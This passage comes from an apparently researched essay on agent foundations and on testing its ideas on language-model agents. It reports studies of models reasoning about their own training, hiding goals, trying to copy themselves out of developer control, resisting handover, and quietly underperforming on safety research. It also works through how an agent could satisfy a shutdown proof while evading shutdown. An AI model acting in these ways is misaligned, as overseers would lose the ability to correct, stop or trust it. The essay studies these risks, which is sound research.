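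Researchers often treat work on corrigibility as separate from agent foundations. Shallow Review's *Theory* page lists nine papers on corrigibility apart from ten on agent foundations and four on tiling agents. Nayebi does both, and says he studies what capable agents must contain and what guarantees people can have about controlling them. His results show that the two are hard to separate, because his theorems about world models apply to agents that are good at long tasks, but his guarantee of corrigibility over many rounds requires an agent that hardly looks beyond its next step.

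## 2025 to 2026: Testing the questions on language-model agents

In 2014 MIRI had no general-purpose AI system to study, which limited the questions it could work on. Language models connected to tools can now take thousands of steps toward a goal, so researchers can check whether questions about ideal agents apply to the agents in use. Some theorists think it is too early for such checks to help their work.

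### Altair's case for working without experiments

Alex Altair of Dovetail defends this view in his 2025 essay *Agent foundations*, which describes the field as neither quite science nor quite mathematics. Scientists explain things they have observed, while mathematicians can prove theorems that correspond to nothing in the world. Altair wants to understand something in the world, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical. When people ask what experiments he plans, he feels that they misunderstand the kind of work he does.

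The agents he worries about don't exist yet, and he wrote that existing models don't show the phenomenon he is trying to understand. He thinks building such an agent to study it would be too dangerous. He also thinks theorists already have the facts they need, because people know the rules behind AI systems, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms. Chemists couldn't have worked out what matter is made of just by thinking, because everyday observations fit too many theories. People don't know what follows from the rules behind AI systems, for instance how many systems with different goals would seek the same things, such as resources.

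Altair is describing what MIRI's first agenda called logical uncertainty. Experiments can still be useful, because running a program is often the quickest way to learn what it outputs, and training a network is one way to find out what the learning rules lead to.

His main precedent is the theory of computation, which applies to any computer, whatever it is made of. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have developed it without knowing anything about transistors. He also points out that physicists worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

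Altair wrote that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers. A reader objected that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, posed by David Hilbert, and that his practical work came later. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident about the history. If the reader is right, Turing's work shows that a theory can be useful even if its inventor had no application in mind, but Turing is a poor example of someone who set out to solve a practical problem by thought alone.

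### Whether the theory must cover people and current models

The longest reply to Altair came from a reader who doesn't work on AI safety. This critic pointed out that theorists can already study humans and language models, which are both partly agent-like, and that anyone can query a language model cheaply. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, why trust it about systems nobody has seen? Altair could answer that the theory applies only to far more capable agents, but then it might not apply to the first powerful AI systems, and safety matters most when those arrive.

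The critic also said that theorists lack some of the facts they need. People behave like agents in some ways but not in others, and the critic thought the most important question in the field might be which aspects of a mind are agent-like. Theorists can't answer this by proof alone, because it is about how existing minds work.

The critic thought Altair's precedents were misleading because people remember the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Computation may also be unusually easy to formalise. Another reader suggested that agency might be more like the subjects complexity scientists study, where observation often comes before theory. For example, biologists had found that an animal's energy use rises roughly as the ¾ power of its mass before Geoffrey West and his colleagues explained this by the networks that distribute resources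 inside the body.

Someone else defended theory by listing ideas that began with thought experiments or mathematics, including Galileo's principle of relativity and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction about the structure of hereditary material. They argued that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few great successes could justify many failures. The critic answered that these ideas had lasted because experiments later confirmed or corrected them, and that a researcher who can't think of a relevant experiment can't discover that a theory is wrong.

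Altair said the critic had exaggerated his position. He had meant experiments such as training networks, and he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality. Once he had a theory that made strong claims, he would look for concrete ways to apply it. After more than three years he did not have such a theory, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more years.

Altair gave a similar answer to a reader who compared the field to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test. He said he wanted a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the reader asked to see some of those predictions.

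Another researcher had predicted that a language model would be fairly good at predicting data drawn from Solomonoff's distribution, using only the examples in its prompt, and reported that this seems to be true. They also cited work by Peter Bloem, who apparently found that training a model on a similar task first makes it better at predicting ordinary text. The researcher called the connection very loose. These results give some support to Solomonoff induction as a description of how real models learn, but they don't show how models choose or keep goals.

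Altair and his critic therefore agree that theorists must eventually test the theory against evidence, but disagree about how long they can wait. Theorists can get evidence sooner by testing partial results, as Richens and colleagues did when they tried their world-model theorem on trained agents. They could also say in advance, without running an experiment, what they would count as evidence against a theory.

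### Language models as embedded agents

In 2026 a newcomer to AI safety wrote an essay that applied Demski and Garrabrant's account of embedded agency to language models. Within a single conversation, a model resembles AIXI because text comes in, text goes out, and the network stays the same. Over a longer period, the boundary between the model and the world is less clear. The model's answers influence what people do, and developers train later models partly on the resulting conversations. On this view, the model is part of the world it acts on and much smaller than that world.

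The essay describes versions of the old problems in current practice. No model can represent the whole human world, so guarantees that assume the truth is among its hypotheses don't apply. People overseeing an AI system more intelligent than themselves face the problem of robust delegation.

The essay's best example is Goodhart's law. Developers often train a language model to score well with a second model, which is trained to predict people's ratings. The essay cites Gao and colleagues, who found in 2022 that more of this training first improves the answers and then makes them worse, because the language model begins to exploit the second model's errors. Their experiment measured the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. In the other cases, the essay mostly gives a known difficulty a new name, which may help people think about it but doesn't test the theory.

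The essay also suggests that language models are unreliable because they don't follow a formal framework for making decisions. That claim is much harder to accept, since people don't follow one either and can still be reliable. The essay is more persuasive when it argues, as MIRI's first agenda did, that testing alone is not enough.

According to the essay, language models are least like embedded agents in reasoning about and improving themselves. Evidence from late 2026 suggests this is changing.

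### Models that reason about their own training

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe reasoning they noticed while reviewing routine tests at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally considered that developers might use its outputs for training. In some cases, it reasoned that misbehaving now could make similar behaviour more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to provoke such reasoning.

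OpenAI found the same kind of reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The model sometimes avoided a behaviour after reasoning that training might reinforce it, and sometimes considered this risk but went ahead. It also wrote requests for some outputs to be excluded from training or given a negative reward.

Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their goals depends on agents foreseeing a change in their goals and judging it by their present ones. In these cases, GLM-5.3 sometimes appeared to do both. This is good evidence that current models can reason this way, and it weakens Altair's claim that they don't show the phenomenon he studies.

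It is much weaker evidence that agents in general have a drive to protect their goals. Højmark and Newman saw the reasoning only occasionally, and GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of learning to seek reward and to reason about how it was being graded. If so, the habit may reflect a particular kind of training more than the nature of agents. They also warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to hide them during training, which is the worst case that Demski and Garrabrant described.

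### Experiments on self-preservation

Other researchers have tried to provoke self-preservation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two such studies. In the study by Lynch and colleagues, a harmful action was the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the model may have been solving the problem the researchers had set. Some models also reasoned about what was good for their organisation instead of their own survival. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a model was more likely to try to copy itself out of its developer's control under conditions designed to trigger such attempts.

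According to the review, both studies relied on artificial crises and gave the models explicit goals. Their results therefore can't show whether an agent is protecting itself as a means to its goals or reacting to an unusual scenario. Neither study looked for subtler behaviour, such as hiding an ability or acquiring resources over a long period. The update-aware reasoning is better evidence in one respect, because nobody set out to cause it.

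*SurvAIval* (2026) describes ways to make Omohundro's prediction easier to measure. An agent asked to hand its work over to a replacement might argue openly against it, delay, secretly misreport what it has done, or interfere with the handover. The researchers separately record how far the agent goes toward preventing the handover, because it can object and still obey, or prevent the handover by stalling politely. The 2015 conditions for corrigibility similarly distinguish between shutting down when told to and having no incentive to prevent the order.

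### Letting models rewrite their instructions

Self-modification was the field's original subject, and researchers can now study a limited form of it. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each prompt started empty. The model would draft a new version, try it in test conversations, and then either adopt it or declare that it had finished.

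Stroganov did 54 runs, giving the model no goal in some, telling it to make itself happier in others, and telling it to create a better version of itself in the rest. Two Claude models chose to stop in every run. GPT-4o chose to stop in only 11% of its runs, and in one run that Stroganov extended, it was still elaborating its prompt after 101 versions. All six models tended to write that they valued honesty, clarity and curiosity, and these values persisted through the rewriting even though the wording changed.

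This looks like the stability that Omohundro predicted, but the evidence is weak. Stroganov measured what the prompts said, not how the models behaved. The underlying network also stayed the same throughout, so the same training may have produced the same values each time. Yudkowsky was worried about an agent that can change the part of itself that holds its goals.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) also measured behaviour. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes each. Its instructions included a short statement of values about how to work. Under "openness", for instance, it was to prefer bold changes, and under "conservation" it was to reuse proven methods. One control group had an irrelevant text, and the other had a statement that the agent had no values.

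On one task, a programming contest problem about drawing a polygon, Liang and colleagues also let the agent edit its values and carry the new version into the next session. They ran each version ten times. The average scores were:

| Starting values | Values fixed | Agent can edit values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
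| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank by about two-thirds, from 60,383 to 20,391. The fall for openness and the rise for conservation were both statistically significant. The edited statements also became longer and more specific to the task.

This would contradict Hibbard's theorem about agents keeping their utility functions if the written values were the agent's utility function, but it is unclear whether they were. If the agent's goal was a high score, the values were only advice, and the theorem allows an agent to change its methods. But the agents that started with openness did worse after editing, so they weren't simply finding better advice.

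Dispositions that the network learned in training may explain both experiments, though neither study tested this. Stroganov's models started with blank prompts, so they may have written down dispositions they already had. Liang and colleagues gave their agents values from outside, and similar dispositions may have pulled the agents back toward their usual way of working. To apply the theory of goal preservation to a language-model agent, researchers first need to know which part of the system holds its goals, and these experiments suggest that it isn't always the part where someone has written them down.

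### Ngo's case for a theory of neural networks

In August 2026, Richard Ngo argued in a retrospective on alignment research that the field had largely given up on deep scientific understanding. He considers agent foundations the only part of the field that consistently seeks new concepts like those behind past scientific revolutions. He had dismissed the subject during his first five years in AI safety, when his work included engineering and forecasting. He took it up only about two years before the retrospective.

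In *What just happened?*, Ngo explains how such theory could help with existing methods. Paul Christiano had written about "prosaic" AI, meaning advanced AI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo thinks both Christiano and MIRI saw an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build an aligned system from scratch. He suggests that companies could instead build neural networks without understanding intelligence, and researchers could use a theory of intelligence to align them.

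This would give the theory the connection to real systems that Dewey was looking for in 2017. It would also make the theorists' task harder in one way, because they couldn't choose a design that suits the theory. They would have to find what the theory describes, such as goals or beliefs, inside a network that someone else has trained.

One reply to the retrospective came from an early contributor whose ideas led to the main result about programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. They saw little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AI systems now in development. They considered it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and left others to decide whether it deserved funding. This is one person's judgement, but they know the work and had no reason to play down its importance.

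Another reader thought intelligence was too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo, who once had the same doubt, replied that people might have said this about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. He accepted that some subjects stay messy, but said it is hard to tell whether a subject is messy or just not yet understood.

The commenters also argued about whether theory should come before engineering. One pointed out that steam engines existed more than a century before thermodynamics. Another answered that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research on heat, but added that Black was more of an experimenter than a theorist. So the history of the steam engine supports doing experiments alongside engineering more than it supports Altair's way of working.

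People also disagree about what counts as agent foundations. One reader listed some promising research in technical AI safety, including causal models of agents and game theory for groups of agents. Ngo replied that he would count at least these two as agent foundations. So people who agree about which results are valuable can still disagree about whether the field has produced any.

### Whether the theory would speed up AI

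Ngo's readers also raised the familiar worry that such theory could speed up AI. One asked what insight could help with alignment but not capabilities, and suggested that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem may have sped up reinforcement learning by making reward a meaningful concept. Another argued that science is riskier than engineering in this respect because its insights apply more widely, and gave the example of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which may have helped people understand what they were trying to build.

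Ngo said he had some intuitions about why agent foundations would help alignment more, but acknowledged that his argument still had a deep gap. Soares and Fallenstein had made the same claim in 2014, also without a way to measure it.

This objection is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the field has little to do with current AI, since a theory that does not apply to neural networks would not make them more capable. If Ngo's plan succeeds, it will make the field more relevant but also increase this risk, because a theory that describes neural networks well enough to change what they do could also help people improve them.

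### Whether "agent" is the right concept

In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether researchers move "a bit too easily" between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. He also asks whether agency is a good way to think about the subject, and what the word should mean.

One of his examples shows why this is difficult. GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model took turns writing two or three words at a time, and solved a logic puzzle with a correct nine-step proof. The pair has a policy in Hutter's sense, since it turns the text so far into the next words. But it is hard to say which model was trying to prove something, or whether the goal belonged to the pair.

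Conitzer and several colleagues have also proved a theorem about AI assistants. Suppose one person asks how to upset a coworker, and another, who suspects a coworker is trying to upset them, asks what to look out for. The same list of tactics would help both. The theorem shows that an assistant can't do all of the following: help well-meaning people as much as possible, avoid giving ill-meaning people the greatest possible help, and give the same advice whoever is asking. The theorem holds whether or not the assistant has goals of its own, so some theoretical questions about AI safety can be studied without the concept of an agent.

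Another researcher prefers to call the field "foundations of intelligent systems". They doubt that future language models will fit the usual picture of an agent, and think a system can reason well without being strongly goal-directed. They also prefer AI that extends people's abilities to AI that acts independently. But their list of relevant research includes *Embedded Agency* and MIRI's work on highly reliable agent design, so the new name would widen the field more than replace it. Because developers now build agents from language models, a theory of intelligent systems would still have to cover agents.

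Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, keep the word "agent" but think the missing theory already exists in cybernetics, the study of control and communication that Norbert Wiener and others developed in the 1940s. Under one of its results, Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, the number of responses a controller has limits how well it can cope with different kinds of disturbance. If the environment can disturb a system in eight distinguishable ways and the controller has only two responses, at least four distinguishable outcomes will remain. Wang and colleagues apply this law to language-model agents, which need enough possible actions and internal states to respond to the differences that matter for a task.

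Wang and colleagues also offer a different account of how agents lose their goals. As an agent works, its context fills up with error messages and intermediate results, and the original instructions influence its behavior less. This can happen without the agent evaluating and choosing a new goal, so Hibbard's theorem doesn't rule it out. They compare it to a body failing to keep its temperature stable. They recommend a fast process that keeps reminding the agent of its task, and a slower one that revises the goal, or asks a person, when the agent repeatedly goes off course.

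Wang and colleagues argue largely by analogy, but goal drift is a practical problem that the older theory of utility functions tends to miss. Their slower process brings back a familiar difficulty, however, because the agent needs some way to tell why it repeatedly goes off course. Its goal may be badly stated, the task may be hard, or people may keep interrupting it, and it should change the goal only in the first case.

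## 2026: Choosing questions when machines can prove theorems

In 2014, one of MIRI's four tests for a problem was whether people could safely leave it to machines. MIRI applied this test to whole topics, and judged that people could hand over computer vision but not the design of correctable agents. Machines can now do much of the work within a topic. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

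Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, in terms that other mathematicians understood. Agent foundations researchers rarely start with such a clear question. They first need a definition, for example of what makes an agent correctable. Then they have to state a theorem, perhaps that every agent of a certain design is correctable, before anyone can try to prove it.

### Handing over the proofs

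After AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, did well on mathematical olympiad problems in 2024, Vanessa Kosoy wrote that good proof assistants would "supercharge" agent foundations and might decide whether it succeeds. She accepted that much of the research is a search for the right formalizations, but she considered proofs a critical part of that search. Theorists often discover that a definition is wrong by working out what follows from it, as they did with the payments that were supposed to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. When a reader worried that research on proof assistants would make AI better at reasoning in general, Kosoy answered that a careful project could keep its methods secret, though she didn't consider Google's parent company careful.

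*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) used AI in roughly the way Kosoy had hoped. It studies programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma, because AI systems meant to check each other might collude instead. One such program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, below a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate.

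Two DupocBots cooperate if the length limit is high enough. Levine explains why, ignoring the limit. Let φ be the statement "both programs cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so φ will be true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove φ. Löb's theorem is also what kept Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents from trusting their successors.

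In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues asked what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues answered this with a symmetry argument:

1. Swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in both programs. DupocBot becomes CupodBot and CupodBot becomes DupocBot, so the same two programs are still playing.
2. The proof system treats the two actions alike, so the swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length. Each search succeeds after the swap if and only if it succeeded before.
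3. So whatever DupocBot did before the swap, the CupodBot that replaces it does the opposite. The two programs therefore always make opposite choices.
4. DupocBot cooperates only if it has proved that CupodBot will too, so it can't be the only one to cooperate.
5. DupocBot therefore defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and theorem statements. Over about two months, AI agents based on Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean proofs. For *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a conference paper from earlier in 2026, people had hand-written the proofs about how its nine programs play each other.

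The answer depends on the exact proof system, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Duclaux and colleagues chose one in which the two actions are interchangeable. If "cooperate" took more symbols to write than "defect", the second step would fail.

Some other matches are still undecided. CupodTrollBot, for example, cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, so it will cooperate with DupocBot. But DupocBot can verify this only by finding a short proof that CupodTrollBot's own search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues connect the existence of such proofs to an unsolved problem in logic about how long a system's proofs must be to show that the system contains no short contradiction.

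According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, the AI safety startup Resolution spent an estimated $135,000 using AI agents to translate Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities into Lean. Resolution uses the theorem to study how neural networks learn, not to study agency. A researcher and several agents first wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature, and another agent then directed the work. It took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. At the same cost per line, the proofs about DupocBot and its relatives would cost about $36,000.

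Solving a new problem can be cheaper than formalizing an old theory. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each of ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, although Willison (2026) points out that it didn't report how many others it had tried without success.

### Finding the definitions

John Wentworth and David Lorell have had less success using language models for new ideas. Wentworth reported in 2026 that Lorell tries to give a model part of their work about once a day. The models are most useful as "Google Search Plus Plus", for finding known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they complete a proof that is technically dense but conceptually simple. On anything novel, they nearly always produce words that sound relevant but make no sense. Lorell was still testing the newest models, and said only that they had improved at what earlier ones already did fairly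 well.

Abram Demski gave a more hopeful report in *What comes with cheap math?* (2026). He and Anson Berns had spent two months using AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, to study when one logical inductor should trust another. Demski couldn't say whether this was faster than working alone, but he felt for the first time that he could "just keep going" and make progress. He had asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, but had not yet read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements. He relied on asking the AI whether they matched the claims it had made in English. Several times this revealed a large gap between the two, and he expected there were more.

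Demski then spent weeks trying to understand the results himself, and called the backlog a kind of "intellectual debt". He also listed ways the model falls short of reality even if every theorem is correct. For instance, its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the model ignores self-fulfilling predictions. Demski thinks an impressive piece of mathematics is now weaker evidence than it used to be that its author has thought hard about the subject.

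His experience and Wentworth's are individual impressions, and stronger models have appeared since. But *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) describes a similar pattern in another field, in a largely automated formalization of a theorem by Alexander Grothendieck. The first version had no gaps in its proofs, but an expert found serious problems with its definitions and the generality of its theorems. The AI agents were good at making local corrections that a computer could check, but remained weak at choosing definitions. Textbooks already contain good definitions for Grothendieck's theorem, while agent-foundations researchers often have none to copy.

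Real AI systems seldom see each other's full code, so Duclaux and colleagues defined a game in which each program receives only a belief about which program it is facing. They proved that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem is useful mainly because someone noticed that the older definition unrealistically assumed that programs could see each other's full code.

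AI is better at producing statements, at least in quantity. In the comments on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), Levine reported that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems while he was writing his survey, and he has published them for mathematicians to work on. One problem in the survey itself is to find how high the length limit must be before two programs like DupocBot cooperate. This problem is easy to delegate because anyone can recognise an answer.

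Other participants doubted that the field's central problems can be put in this form. One called many of them either ill-defined or too hard, and gave logical counterfactuals as an example. A false mathematical supposition doesn't describe anything that exists, so even listing the properties that a theory of such suppositions should have takes philosophical progress. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, didn't think it was feasible to direct newcomers to the parts of alignment that matter. Researchers who can't explain a problem to a capable mathematician will probably have trouble explaining it to a machine.

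### A correct proof about the wrong thing

Suppose that an agent controls the robots in a warehouse, and its makers want a proof that they can shut it down. They define "shut down" as sending no commands to the robots, and state this theorem:

for every time t and every later time s, if someone presses the button at t, the agent sends no command at s

The button stays down once someone presses it, and the agent's program checks the button before sending each command. The proof is therefore short, and Lean accepts it.

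A harmful agent could satisfy the same theorem. Before anyone presses the button, it could start a different program on another computer and let that program run the robots. It could also lock its makers out of the room with the button. Nobody would then press the button, so the theorem would hold whatever the agent did.

The makers could also require that no program started by the agent sends commands. But the agent could leave instructions with a person, or give the robots a month's work in advance. To exclude every such case, the makers would have to define which later events count as the agent's doing. This raises Demski and Garrabrant's problem of where an agent ends and the rest of the world begins. The makers could instead assume that the agent has no access to other computers or to people. That assumption makes a stronger theorem easy to prove, but it may be false of the actual warehouse.

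Miranda writes in *Asking the Right Question* (2026) that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all". He is still optimistic about using Lean to oversee AI, because people need to check only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. This saves a lot of work for Fermat's last theorem, which takes one line to state and hundreds of pages to prove. It would save less for a theorem about shutdown, whose definitions would have to describe computers, buildings and people. Demski's experience suggests that researchers are tempted to skip even this checking.

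Lean lets people safely accept proofs from a machine they distrust, because its checker will reject a mistake whatever the machine's motives. No comparable checker can confirm that a definition captures what people meant. A system with a reason to avoid shutdown could therefore suggest the warehouse definition and then give only valid proofs about it.

A checker also can't show whether a machine that fails to find a proof was really trying. Snider admits that if Claude had called the Riemann hypothesis too difficult, Alpöge probably wouldn't have noticed anything wrong. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without saying so.

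Snider still considers the Riemann proof good news. AI systems became superhuman at research before they gained broad independence in the world, and Claude was reliable enough to work unsupervised for weeks. He thinks a similar system might be able to do safety research. A commenter replied that this depends on whether there is a solution to find. The commenter suspected that no alignment would hold against a superintelligence that wanted to escape it, in which case a better researcher could only report that the task was impossible. The proof is good evidence for Snider's claim about Claude's persistence, but Claude did not have to decide what to prove.

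### Whether to start what people can't finish

The usual argument against slow theory is that a theory that needs twenty more years of human work will be useless if powerful AI arrives in five. MIRI reasoned in much this way when it closed its Agent Foundations team in 2024.

Vladimir Nesov (2025) replied in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people don't have to finish the theory themselves. Once AI systems can do alignment research, people can direct them to continue an incomplete line of work. The better people already understand the work, the better they can direct it, so partial progress is valuable even if it has no practical use for decades. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study.

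Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that someone must then choose to spend computing power on the theory. He expected the leaders of AI companies to make that choice, so he thought theorists should make their work credible to those leaders. Wentworth disagreed, because anyone can already use models nearly as good as the best for their own research, and he expected this to continue. Others answered that companies might keep their strongest systems or most of their computing power for themselves.

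Another critic guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. If so, theory is the better choice only if, without short timelines, it would be worth more than ten times as much as alternatives such as safety work on current models. The critic also feared that a flawed theory would entrench bad ideas in later research, and suspected theorists of looking for reasons to continue their work.

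Theoretical work can still be the better choice for someone who is unsure when powerful AI will arrive, even if an early arrival would reduce the work's value tenfold. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each scenario by its probability and by how much one's work would achieve in it. Suppose a theoretical project is worth 1 if AI arrives soon and 10 if it arrives late, and the chance of an early arrival is 40%. The project is worth 6.4 on average, which is more than an alternative worth 5 in both cases. If the chance of an early arrival were 60%, the project would be worth only 4.6, and the alternative would be the better choice.

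The DupocBot result gives Nesov's reply some support. Critch and colleagues left a precise question open in 2022, and four years later AI agents wrote most of the formal proof that answers it. MIRI asked for a theory of logical counterfactuals in 2014, but no one can yet give a machine a statement to prove, because researchers still don't agree on what the theory must do. Theorists who expect machines to continue their work therefore have a reason to spend their time on definitions and leave many of the proofs for later.
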